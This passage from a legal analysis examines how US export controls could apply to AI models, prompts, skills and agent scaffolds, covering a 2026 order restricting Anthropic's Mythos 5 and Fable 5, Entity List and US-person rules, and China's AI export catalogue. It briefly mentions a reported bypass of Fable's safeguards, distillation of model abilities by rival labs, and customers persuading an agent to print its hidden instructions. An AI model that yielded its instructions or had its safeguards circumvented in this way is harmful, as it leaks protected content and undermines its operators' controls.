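An AI company is in much the same position as the storefront, because it runs its own program on the customer's data. However, BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". A photo editor's output rarely contains controlled technology, but a model's answer might contain an unpublished rule for cooling a turbine blade. The opinion therefore protects the provider from the claim that it has exported the program, but doesn't settle whether the program's output is an export of controlled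 technology.

These are also opinions on particular facts. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Neither the 2009 nor the 2014 letter addresses a program whose answers can be used to train another program to do the same work.

### The order of 12 June 2026

BIS can send an is-informed letter without a public rule or comment period. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets it send one about any item subject to the regulations, including an EAR99 item, if BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, among them China and Russia. Just Security notes that broader, public restrictions often follow is-informed letters.

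Anthropic received its letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Three days earlier, the company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use with added safeguards. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, the letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

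The order followed a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave the risk of diversion as the reason for it. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The letter did not explain what those users would do with them.

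Besides section 744.22, Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The letter did not rely on 4E091, the entry for model weights, which BIS was not enforcing and which did not cover hosted access.

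Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, including those it employed. Because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

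The operative sentence, as Bloomberg quoted it, mentions exporting and transferring the models but not using them. Under the cloud opinions, that wording might have left ordinary customers unaffected. A company facing criminal penalties could hardly rely on that reading, and Lutnick's next letter showed that he also meant to cover use.

That letter came on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick had decided safeguards were good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to export the model to more than 100 listed US institutions and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Giving an American employee of an American bank access to a model in the United States had never been an export, even under the government's theory. The list helped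 by letting Anthropic serve a whole institution without checking each user's nationality.

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the weaker of the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that Lutnick kept the right to alter the list at any time.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He relied on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to his statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

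### The legal case for the order

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic staff who handle the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A court might still see weights as closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes, because nobody can read them as they read a manual. But BIS had already listed weights as technology in 2025, and the order would probably have survived a court challenge as applied to these employees.

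Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the government needs another argument for treating their use as an export. One argument is based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models in this way. If enough use transfers much of what a model can do, the government can argue that access is a slow form of export.

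This is a good reason to control some users, but it is not enough to support the order. A lawyer in Paris who asks for ten contract summaries cannot train a rival model on them. Even a laboratory that collects millions of answers ends up with weights it trained itself, not Anthropic's. The Harvard essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, which is laborious but possible. That possibility does not make sharing object code inside the United States a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But the company sends those users answers, not the model.

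Lutnick could also have relied on the paragraph on software licence keys, which requires the same authorisation for a key that lets someone use software as for the software itself. The government could have argued that if Anthropic needed a licence to send Fable 5 to France, it also needed one to email a French customer a new API key. This argument is serious on a literal reading, but it depends on calling the model software, and it would make every login to a hosted program a possible export. When BIS added the paragraph in 2024, it gave no sign that it meant to overturn its cloud opinions. The argument also would not have stopped existing customers from using the keys they already had.

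Even if a model's answers can be controlled technology, that would not make every use of the model an export of the model.

### The objections

The law firm Mayer Brown described the order as novel in treating a whole model, not just its weights or source code, as an item Commerce can control, and in treating access to the model as an export. It noted that companies had widely relied on the three cloud opinions, which were still on BIS's website. It also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

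An is-informed letter can require a licence for exports that did not need one before, but it does not change the definition of an export. The letter therefore did not make a French customer's use of Fable 5 an export on 12 June if it was not one the day before.

The order's worldwide reach was another problem, because section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The government's best answer is that "diversion" includes indirect routes, so a model can reach a Chinese agency through a customer in another country. Semafor reported that officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern might justify restricting certain customers in friendly countries, but it doesn't explain well why the order restricted every foreigner, including engineers whom Anthropic had hired and could vet.

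The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under sanctions law, which sets a precedent for controlling services. But the Commerce Department cannot simply adopt the Treasury's definition, because the Treasury acts under a different statute, which covers transactions as well as exports and exempts "informational materials" from control.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Reddie thinks regulators have good reason to care about use, since most of the harm would come from it. But the present regulations control the movement of items. The critics have the better case about ordinary users, based on the text of the regulations and BIS's past statements.

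### Congress, Kessler and the lawsuit

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the evidence of military-intelligence use. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

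At a House hearing in July, Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said there had been no interagency review and that the department did not need one, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of a letter under section 744.22, but it does not cover § 4817, the letter's other legal basis, which has its own procedure.

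Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations. A congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed out. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

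The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software. It had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal district court in Washington to have the order set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond ECRA. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

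The government withdrew the order a week later, and the court does not seem to have ruled on whether it was lawful. The withdrawal let the government argue that nothing was left to decide. Legion could have replied that stopping voluntarily does not normally end a case if the defendant remains free to start again. Lutnick's reservation of rights on 26 June and Kessler's remark in July would both have supported that reply. Without a ruling, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and threat of penalties.

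### Skills on a server, downloaded or uploaded

The definitions of export and release lead to different results for the same skill, depending on where it runs and what the user sees. Suppose the engineering firm sells the use of its turbine-blade agent. These are the results for each kind of material in the skill:

| What the foreign person does | Written design rules | Python scripts | Compiled scripts |
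|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the material abroad | Export | Export | Export |
| Reads or receives it in the United States | Deemed export | Deemed export | No deemed export |
| Uses it on a US server and sees only the results | No export unless the results reveal the rules | No export | No export |

The firm would need a licence to let a customer in Germany download the two controlled cooling rules, but it normally wouldn't need one for the contract-review prompt.

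#### A skill that stays on a US server

A German customer uploads a blade's dimensions, the agent runs the firm's scripts on an American server, and the customer gets back a list of metal temperatures. Under the 2014 opinion, the firm has not exported the scripts, even if 9D004.f covers them.

If the agent explains its answer by quoting the two written rules, the firm has sent controlled technology to Germany. It has probably also done so if the agent returns a finished drawing detailed enough to contain the same unpublished knowledge. A customer might also persuade the agent to print its instructions. Keeping the file on its server would not protect the firm, because the text would still have left the country. The firm could reduce this risk by letting the agent call a compiled program that applies the rules, and keeping their text out of the model's input.

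#### A skill that a foreign customer downloads

Downloading is an ordinary export, wherever the model is hosted. Many coding agents run on the customer's computer and contact a hosted model only for replies. If such an agent fetches a private skill, stores it on a laptop in Munich and sends it to a model in Virginia, the firm has exported the skill to Germany, even if the customer never opens the folder. A company that thinks of its whole product as a cloud service could easily miss this.

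#### A skill that a foreign user uploads

When a German company uploads its own skill to a model in the United States, the upload is an import into the United States, not an export from it. But the EAR cover all items in the country, whatever their origin, so the skill can become subject to US control when it arrives, and sending it back can be an export.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that a provider is not the exporter when a customer exports stored data or the results of its own computation. The foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, since the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. This leaves it unclear who would be responsible. The opinion also concerned customers who ran programs that the provider could not see. An AI company contributes much more when its own model improves the German firm's cooling rules and sends them back, so the same answer may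 not apply.

An American firm that sends its turbine skill to a hosted model on servers in Ireland exports the skill to Ireland. The exemption for files that stay encrypted from end to end would probably not apply, because the provider has to decrypt the text before the model can process it.

#### A closed library that a foreign employee reads

Suppose the firm keeps all its skills in an internal library in Ohio. Its German engineer can use the contract-review prompt and the ordinary coding tools, because neither needs a licence for Germany. The library's search page might show her the turbine skill's one-line description, which reveals none of the controlled rules, but opening the skill's reference file would be a release of those rules.

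She could receive the rules without ever opening it, if she asks the firm's agent why a cooling passage has a certain shape and the agent loads the skill to answer her. The firm therefore has to apply its access restrictions to the agent as well as the folder, so that an agent working for her can load only the skills she is allowed to read.

### Whether "the model" includes its prompt and scaffold

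Anthropic serves a model's weights together with other components, normally a system prompt, filters that check requests and answers, and often a scaffold that lets the model use tools. The June letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", but the published accounts of it include no definition of a model, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic would have needed a licence to send a foreign employee the system prompt alone.

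A broad reading has some support. The letter named Fable 5 separately from Mythos 5, although press reports describe Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. If much of the difference lay outside the weights, the name "Fable 5" would seem to refer to the whole product that customers used. An order against foreign access also stops people from using everything that comes with the model, whatever the legal status of each part.

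For files sent separately, the narrow reading is better. If the system prompt were part of the model, Anthropic could have produced a different model, outside the order, by changing a paragraph of text. It also wouldn't make sense for the order to cover a scaffold that works with older models, since the restrictions left those models available. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could presumably have kept repairing such a scaffold and testing it with an older model. The weights stay the same when a company changes the prompt or the tools, so "model" most naturally refers to the weights. It is still unclear how this reading applies to a fine-tuned copy, which the January 2025 rule addressed expressly for foreign models.

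The distinction may matter little in practice. Nothing suggests that the order covered the code and prompts Legion had written for Fable 5, and Legion could have sent them to its Canadian staff, but they were much less useful while the model was off.

BIS could also write an is-informed letter that names a scaffold. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including software such as a private scaffold. If foreign customers download the scaffold and run it on their own computers, the company exports it with each download, so the letter would avoid the main objection to the Anthropic order. BIS would still need evidence of the military-intelligence risk. A letter that named only a prompt would face the earlier problem that ordinary prose may not be an item under the EAR, unless the prompt contained technology such as the turbine rules.

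## Controls on users and uses that apply to unlisted items

An item with no entry on the control list can still need an export licence. The engineering firm's general coding scaffold is EAR99, at least in the version without encryption, and the firm can usually send it to Germany or Brazil without a licence. But it needs one to send the scaffold to an embargoed country, to many companies on a list that BIS keeps, or to anyone it knows will use it for certain weapons or for military intelligence.

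The same goes for a private library of skills that contains scripts. A library that contains only prose, such as the contract-review prompt, may be outside the EAR, in which case most of these limits do not apply to it. A classification would not settle whether it is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not let anyone rely on one as a finding that the item is subject to the EAR. If the firm adds a script to the prompt's folder, the limits apply to the script.

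### What triggers each requirement

| Rule | When it applies | Must the person know? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | The item is going to an embargoed country, such as North Korea | No | Nearly everything subject to the EAR |
| Entity List | A listed organisation is a party to the transaction | No | Whatever its entry states, often everything subject to the EAR |
| Weapons uses (sections 744.2 to 744.5) | Someone will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain missiles and drones, or nuclear-powered vessels | Yes | Items subject to the EAR |
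| Military intelligence (744.22) | The item is for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia | Yes, unless BIS has sent a notice | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Support by US persons (744.6) | A US person helps with certain weapons or military-intelligence activities | Yes | Services, and items outside the EAR |
| Data centres (744.24) | Advanced chips will supply a lot of computing power to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries | Yes | Those chips and related software and technology |

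BIS relied on section 744.22 of the EAR for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Part 744 covers users and uses, and another of its sections restricts exports to people the Treasury has blocked under certain sanctions programmes.

"Knowledge" is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech. The law firm Steptoe notes that it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Suppose a customer in China orders the coding scaffold for "general research", but its engineers ask the seller to connect it to a store of intercepted radio messages. The seller could not avoid section 744.22 by not asking who the engineers work for.

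### Selling the scaffold to a listed company

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. BIS adds to it often, and in March 2025 it announced 82 additions in one day, most of them in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 82 Entities to Entity List* (2025). Twelve of the 82 had tried to buy controlled items illegally for China's military or had other ties to Chinese military users.

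Suppose a Chinese robotics company on the Entity List wants to buy the firm's closed coding scaffold to fix bugs in its warehouse software. The company's entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, which include the scaffold because it is unpublished American software. The firm therefore needs a licence, even though the scaffold is EAR99 and the intended use is harmless. This requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*. Most licence exceptions are also unavailable for listed companies.

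The result changes with small changes to the sale:

- If the robotics company buys through a branch in China that trades under another name, the firm still needs a licence, because the branch is legally part of the listed company.
- If the buyer is a separate German subsidiary, the parent's entry does not currently cover it. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to foreign companies that listed ones own by 50 percent or more, but it suspended this rule in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Even now, the firm may not sell to the subsidiary if it knows that the scaffold will go on to the parent.
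- If the firm keeps the scaffold on its own American server and the company only sends in code and gets back corrections, BIS's cloud opinions suggest that the firm exports no software.

If the company was listed after it bought the scaffold, the firm would need a licence for each later update, because each update is a new export. The Entity List does not apply to published scaffolds, so the company could still download one, and the listing would probably do little to limit its access to scaffolds.

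### Help from US persons

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons" may do, even if they send no controlled item. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. The firm's German engineer in Ohio is therefore a US person under this section, despite being a foreign person under the deemed export rules.

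The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids US persons to "support" any of these without a licence:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in certain exempt countries
- missiles in certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and some plants that make their ingredients
- military-intelligence uses or users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the most heavily embargoed countries

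A military-intelligence user is, roughly, an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation within a country's armed forces. BIS added this category in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

Support includes moving an item that is outside the EAR between or within foreign countries for such a use. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the use or user. The second part matters most for prompts because a service does not have to produce an item, so it can apply whether or not prose counts as software.

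Suppose a Chinese military-intelligence unit hires an American consultant in Singapore to write prompts for a downloaded Chinese model to sort intercepted messages by urgency. She needs a licence because she knows that her work will help the unit, even though the prompts contain no code or controlled technology and nothing comes from the United States. BIS would review her application with a presumption of denial.

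The help also does not have to concern intelligence. If the unit's purchasing office hires her to write a prompt for reviewing furniture contracts, she is still performing a service that benefits a military-intelligence user. The definition's examples include financing and freight forwarding, so BIS clearly meant to cover more than secret work.

The same applies to tuning a scaffold. Suppose the consultant downloads a published scaffold, changes its loop so that it makes fewer unnecessary calls to the model, and installs it for the unit. Her service is subject to the EAR even though the scaffold is not. Section 744.6 also has a rule about help for advanced chip factories in China. BIS expressly excluded published information and software from that rule, but not from the rules on weapons and military intelligence.

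The section is harder to apply to someone who publishes a scaffold for everyone. The better reading is that the author supports a particular user only by doing something for that user. She has not supported a Chinese unit that merely downloads the scaffold she posted, but she probably has if the unit then writes to her under its own name and she fixes a bug for it. A literal reader could say that posting useful code is a service that the author knows may benefit every intelligence agency in the world, but then the exemption for published material would protect hardly any useful software.

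A Chinese army unit that only repairs trucks is not a military-intelligence user, so the section does not cover writing a maintenance prompt for it. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed to also cover support for military users, military production and other intelligence services, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include this. Where another department already requires a licence for the same work, as the State Department does for defence services, the US person applies to that department instead of BIS.

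BIS can also notify a person individually that a planned activity needs a licence because it could amount to support. It may do so orally, with written notice following within two working days. Someone who already knows what the work is for cannot use the lack of a notice as a defence.

### The May 2025 statement on training

One of the three guidance documents that BIS issued in May 2025 is a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It concerns training for companies headquartered in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. According to Akin Gump, BIS warned that three activities may need a licence if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

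- exporting advanced chips to anyone who will use them for such training
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for it
- as a US person, providing any support or service that may assist it

The third of these can apply to people who write prompts and agent code, because developers use agents to prepare training data, run experiments and repair failed training runs. For example, an American engineer who tunes such an agent for a Shanghai company needs a licence if she knows the company is training a model to analyse intercepted messages for military intelligence. If the company is training a model to recommend shoes, she has no reason under this statement to apply for one.

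The statement added little to the law, but in it BIS showed companies how it reads the older rules. Section 744.6 already covered the engineer, and it would cover her equally if she wrote prompts for the model after training. BIS also warned that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company has broken no US rule. A foreign agent developer that uses only published American code could therefore still lose access to unpublished American software.

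### The November 2026 control on data centres

The May 2025 statement left a gap. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that, once the diffusion rule was gone, no US export control would stop a cloud company from using lawfully obtained chips to develop ordinary commercial AI for Chinese customers. BIS addressed this on 19 November 2026 by adding section 744.24.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is about 2,500 chips at the 4,800-unit threshold in the older chip controls, or far fewer of the fastest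 chips.

Morrison Foerster explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work and data as if they were one. If a Chinese-owned customer uses 7,000,000 units in Ireland and 6,000,000 in a linked centre in Norway, the total is 13,000,000 and the control applies. It also applies if a centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. In that case, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. Centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

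The control covers certain listed chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology. A general coding scaffold is none of these, even if the model it calls runs on a controlled chip. A program specially designed to operate the controlled chips could be covered. If a Chinese-owned company runs the firm's scaffold in the Irish centre, section 744.24 restricts the supply of chips to the centre but does not require a licence for the scaffold. The firm must still check whether the customer is listed and what the scaffold will be used for.

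The rule can still make agent code less useful by limiting the computing power available to run it. This would matter to a company that trains very large models or runs many thousands of agents, but it would hardly affect a small engineering team. At two bytes per weight, the open-weight Qwen-3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single advanced chip, so a team using a turbine-design skill with that model would be far below the threshold.

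### A foreign product that contains US skills

American skills can also reach a restricted customer inside a foreign product. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 10 percent of its value for the most heavily embargoed countries, or generally more than 25 percent for others. At or below these "de minimis" levels, the product is outside the EAR unless another rule covers it.

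Whether US content counts as controlled depends on where the product is going. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, US content counts only if it would itself need a licence for that country under the Country Chart or the embargo rules. The company must not use part 744, which includes the Entity List and the rules on weapons and military intelligence, when deciding what counts. EAR99 content therefore counts for North Korea but not for China, even if the Chinese customer is on the Entity List.

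Suppose a German company pays the engineering firm $300,000 to build its skills into a German agent program. The German company has orders worth $500,000 and expects another $1,500,000 in sales. BIS allows a seller of foreign software to include a documented estimate of future sales in the product's value:

```
value of the program   $500,000 + $1,500,000 = $2,000,000
US share               $300,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 15%
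```

If the seller used only the orders it already had, the share would be 60 percent. With the estimate, these are the results for three kinds of US content, assuming that each makes up the whole 15 percent:

| US content | Program sent to China | Program sent to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| General coding scripts (EAR99) | Not subject to the EAR, because the scripts do not count | Subject, because 15% is over the 10% limit |
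| Cooling-passage scripts (9D004.f) | Not subject, because 15% is under the 25% limit | Subject |
| Written cooling rules (9E003.a.5) | Subject at any percentage | Subject at any percentage |

The firm would need a licence to sell its coding scripts directly to the listed robotics company in China. But the German company could include the same scripts in its program and sell it to that customer without a US licence, unless another rule applied, such as a foreign direct product rule. An American employee who arranged the sale would still have to comply with section 744.6 if the customer was a military-intelligence unit.

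The cooling rules have no minimum because BIS makes an exception for the most sensitive engine technology "when redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled abroad". Under this wording, if an agent in Munich loads the two American rules and writes a new German design procedure from them, the procedure remains subject to the EAR, however little of it is American. For less sensitive technology, a company that wants to rely on the percentages must first report its calculation to BIS and wait 30 days.

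The hardest question for skills is whether they count as part of the foreign program. BIS treats US content as incorporated only if it is essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in its sale, and exported with it. These conditions were written for equipment. An agent usually runs without any particular skill, and a user can take the folder out and load it into another agent. BIS could therefore treat the folder as a separate American item, which is subject to the EAR whatever its share of the price. The German company would have a better case for incorporation if its program could not work without the scripts, and almost no case for a skill that customers download later.

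The percentages do not apply to code that the German company merely writes with American help, because BIS does not regard technology or source code used to design or produce foreign software as incorporated in it. If the company's programmers use the firm's scaffold to write their own program, and the finished program contains none of the scaffold, the scaffold does not count toward the program's US content.

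## How a control on skills and scaffolds could be written

BIS can already restrict a skill because of the engineering in it or because of who will receive it. No entry on the control list restricts a skill because it makes an AI model more capable. BIS could write such a control in at least four ways, with these results for the engineering firm's files:

| Basis of the control | Contract-review prompt | Turbine-blade skill | Security-testing skill | Coding scaffold |
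|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for a controlled model | No | No | No | No |
| Performance with a reference model | No | Only if BIS tests engine design | Probably | Only if it beats free scaffolds |
| Named technologies | No | Only if an entry names engine design | Yes, if an entry names vulnerability discovery | No |
| Order to one company | Only if the prompt is an item under the EAR | Yes | Yes | Yes |

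Whichever option BIS chose, the existing entries for engines and hacking tools would still apply, so the firm would need a licence to send its two cooling rules to Germany.

Any new control would also have to address prose, since a prompt in plain English is probably not software and may not be technology either. BIS could probably widen its definition of technology without Congress, because ECRA describes the term loosely, as including foundational information and know-how. But a model can follow almost any text, so a definition that covered all instructions a model could use would include cookbooks and office memos. BIS would have to limit the definition to text written or adapted for a model.

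### Software made for a controlled model

The option closest to existing practice is to control a model and then the things made for it. BIS would first need a new entry for weights, since it has removed 4E091. The entry for software could then read:

> "Software" "specially designed" for the operation of a model controlled by the weights entry, and instructions written for that purpose in any language.

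If BIS wrote "use" instead of "operation" and kept its present meaning for instructions, the control would apply only to instructions that cover all six activities from operation to refurbishing, which no prompt does.

This entry would cover the code a laboratory writes to run its largest model efficiently across many chips. Someone who had stolen the weights would want that code, so the entry could support a control on weights.

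It would cover none of the firm's four files, because all of them work with several models. A company with a more specialised scaffold could often avoid the control too, by developing the scaffold for a published model as well as the controlled one and keeping records that satisfy the release for mixed use.

The main problem with an entry for software made for controlled models is that it would miss the files most likely to help a foreign user, which are those written for a model the user already has. For example, notes that Claude Opus wrote for the open-weight model Qwen raised Qwen's score. Qwen's weights are public, so a weights entry like the one from January 2025 would not cover them, and the software entry would therefore not cover the notes. BIS would instead be restricting files for people who have no model to use them with.

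### Performance with a reference model

BIS could instead ignore what a file was made for and measure what it does. It would choose a reference model, run it on a test of some dangerous ability with and without the file, and compare the scores. An entry about cyberattacks could read:

> Software or instructions that raise the reference model's score on the Department's test by 15 points or more, to at least 60 out of 100.

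The choice of reference model can change the result completely. Suppose the firm's security-testing skill has these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Reference model | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 20 | 45 | 25 | No, because it stays below 60 |
| Best open-weight model | 48 | 66 | 18 | Yes |
| Best closed model | 82 | 84 | 2 | No, because the gain is below 15 |

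Dropping one of the two conditions would not help. If BIS required only a score of 60, an empty file would need a licence when tested with the closed model, which scores 82 on its own. If BIS required only a gain of 15 points, a beginner's guide could need a licence because it helps the small model with easy problems. A skill can even help one model and harm another, as Anthropic's spreadsheet skill did with GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

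The best open-weight model is probably the right reference model, since a foreign user who cannot get the best American models can still download it. But the best open-weight model changes often, and each time it does, a file could become controlled or stop being controlled without anyone editing it. BIS could keep one reference model for a year and announce the next in advance. Exporters would then know which model to test against, though by the end of the year the test might be a poor measure of what foreign users could do.

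Scaffolds need a different comparison. A model without one would fail most of the test, so every scaffold would seem to add dozens of points. BIS would have to compare each scaffold with a good free one, and the firm's coding scaffold would then probably not be controlled.

Such a control would also have practical problems. Exporters now classify their own products, but here they would need the test to do so. If BIS published it, companies could tune their files to score just under the limit, and attackers could practice on the test problems. A company could also stay under the limit by splitting a skill in two, with each half adding only eight points. And, as BIS learned from its 2015 draft on hacking tools, an entry that describes a dangerous function also covers defenders unless it excludes them.

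### Named technologies, as in China

A government can also name the technologies it wants to control and leave officials to decide which files belong to them. A US entry could read:

> Technology for finding software vulnerabilities with the help of an AI model.

This would cover the firm's security-testing skill but none of its other files. The main difficulty is how exact to make the name. A broad name like this one could cover a textbook exercise as well as a serious attack tool, but a precise one can go out of date quickly, as the 2020 entry on satellite image software showed.

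China has controlled technology in this way since 2001. Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export has two parts, one for prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and one for restricted technologies, which require an export licence. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) draws up the catalogue with other departments under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law.

In August 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, speech synthesis, automated exam marking and interactive interfaces for AI. At the time, the US government was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. TikTok depends on its recommendation system, so the entry on recommendation gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included that system.

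#### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), divides the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

The prohibited part of the draft covers high-performance agents used specially or mainly in highly sensitive settings, such as critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to MOFCOM's official answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

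If the United States copied these three items, the security-testing skill would fall under the restricted one. If the skill also wrote working exploits, officials might put it under the prohibited one. The coding scaffold would not be controlled, because the firm uses it for everything. These items would even allow the firm to sell the scaffold to an army, as long as the army was not the scaffold's main user.

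MOFCOM also answers some questions that US rules leave open. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad is an export of technology, but letting foreign customers use it through an API, an app or a web page is not, nor is putting a lightweight version on their devices. This exclusion is for large-model technology, so a company selling hosted use of a restricted agent can't be certain it applies.

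In the United States, the firm may post its cooling rules online without asking BIS. China would exclude technology that is already public, but a company would need a licence to release restricted AI technology as open source. The ministry promises to grant these licences automatically, more or less as soon as a company files. The government would therefore learn of each release beforehand, and could later make the licences harder to get.

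MOFCOM says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington.

Part of the scheme is already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies and state who will receive the technology, what it is for and how much they expect to be paid. Transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put technology located in China under a foreign owner or controller all count as exports. The last of these is roughly what had worried Chinese officials about a company called Manus.

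#### The Manus case

Manus, a company that began in China and moved to Singapore, sold an AI agent that could carry out long tasks by itself. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Much of what the company had built was therefore a scaffold.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025, for about $2 billion according to Caixin Global (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta promised to end all Chinese ownership of the company and close its operations in China.

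On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said officials would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, which cites the Financial Times, officials had begun to consider whether Manus's move of staff and technology to Singapore and its sale to Meta required an export licence.

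This was a hard question because Meta was buying an unusual asset. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes it as a team, a system and the knowledge of how to run it. The 2020 additions fitted this asset badly because Manus did not sell a recommendation system, and an official would have had to stretch the item on interactive interfaces to cover an agent that plans and carries out work.

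The government stopped the deal without publicly settling this question. On 27 April, after a foreign investment review, it prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the purchase. Quartz (2026) identifies the agency as the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body. Meta had said in March that the deal met all legal requirements. Quartz also cites a Reuters report that China had summoned the two founders to Beijing that month and then barred them from leaving the country.

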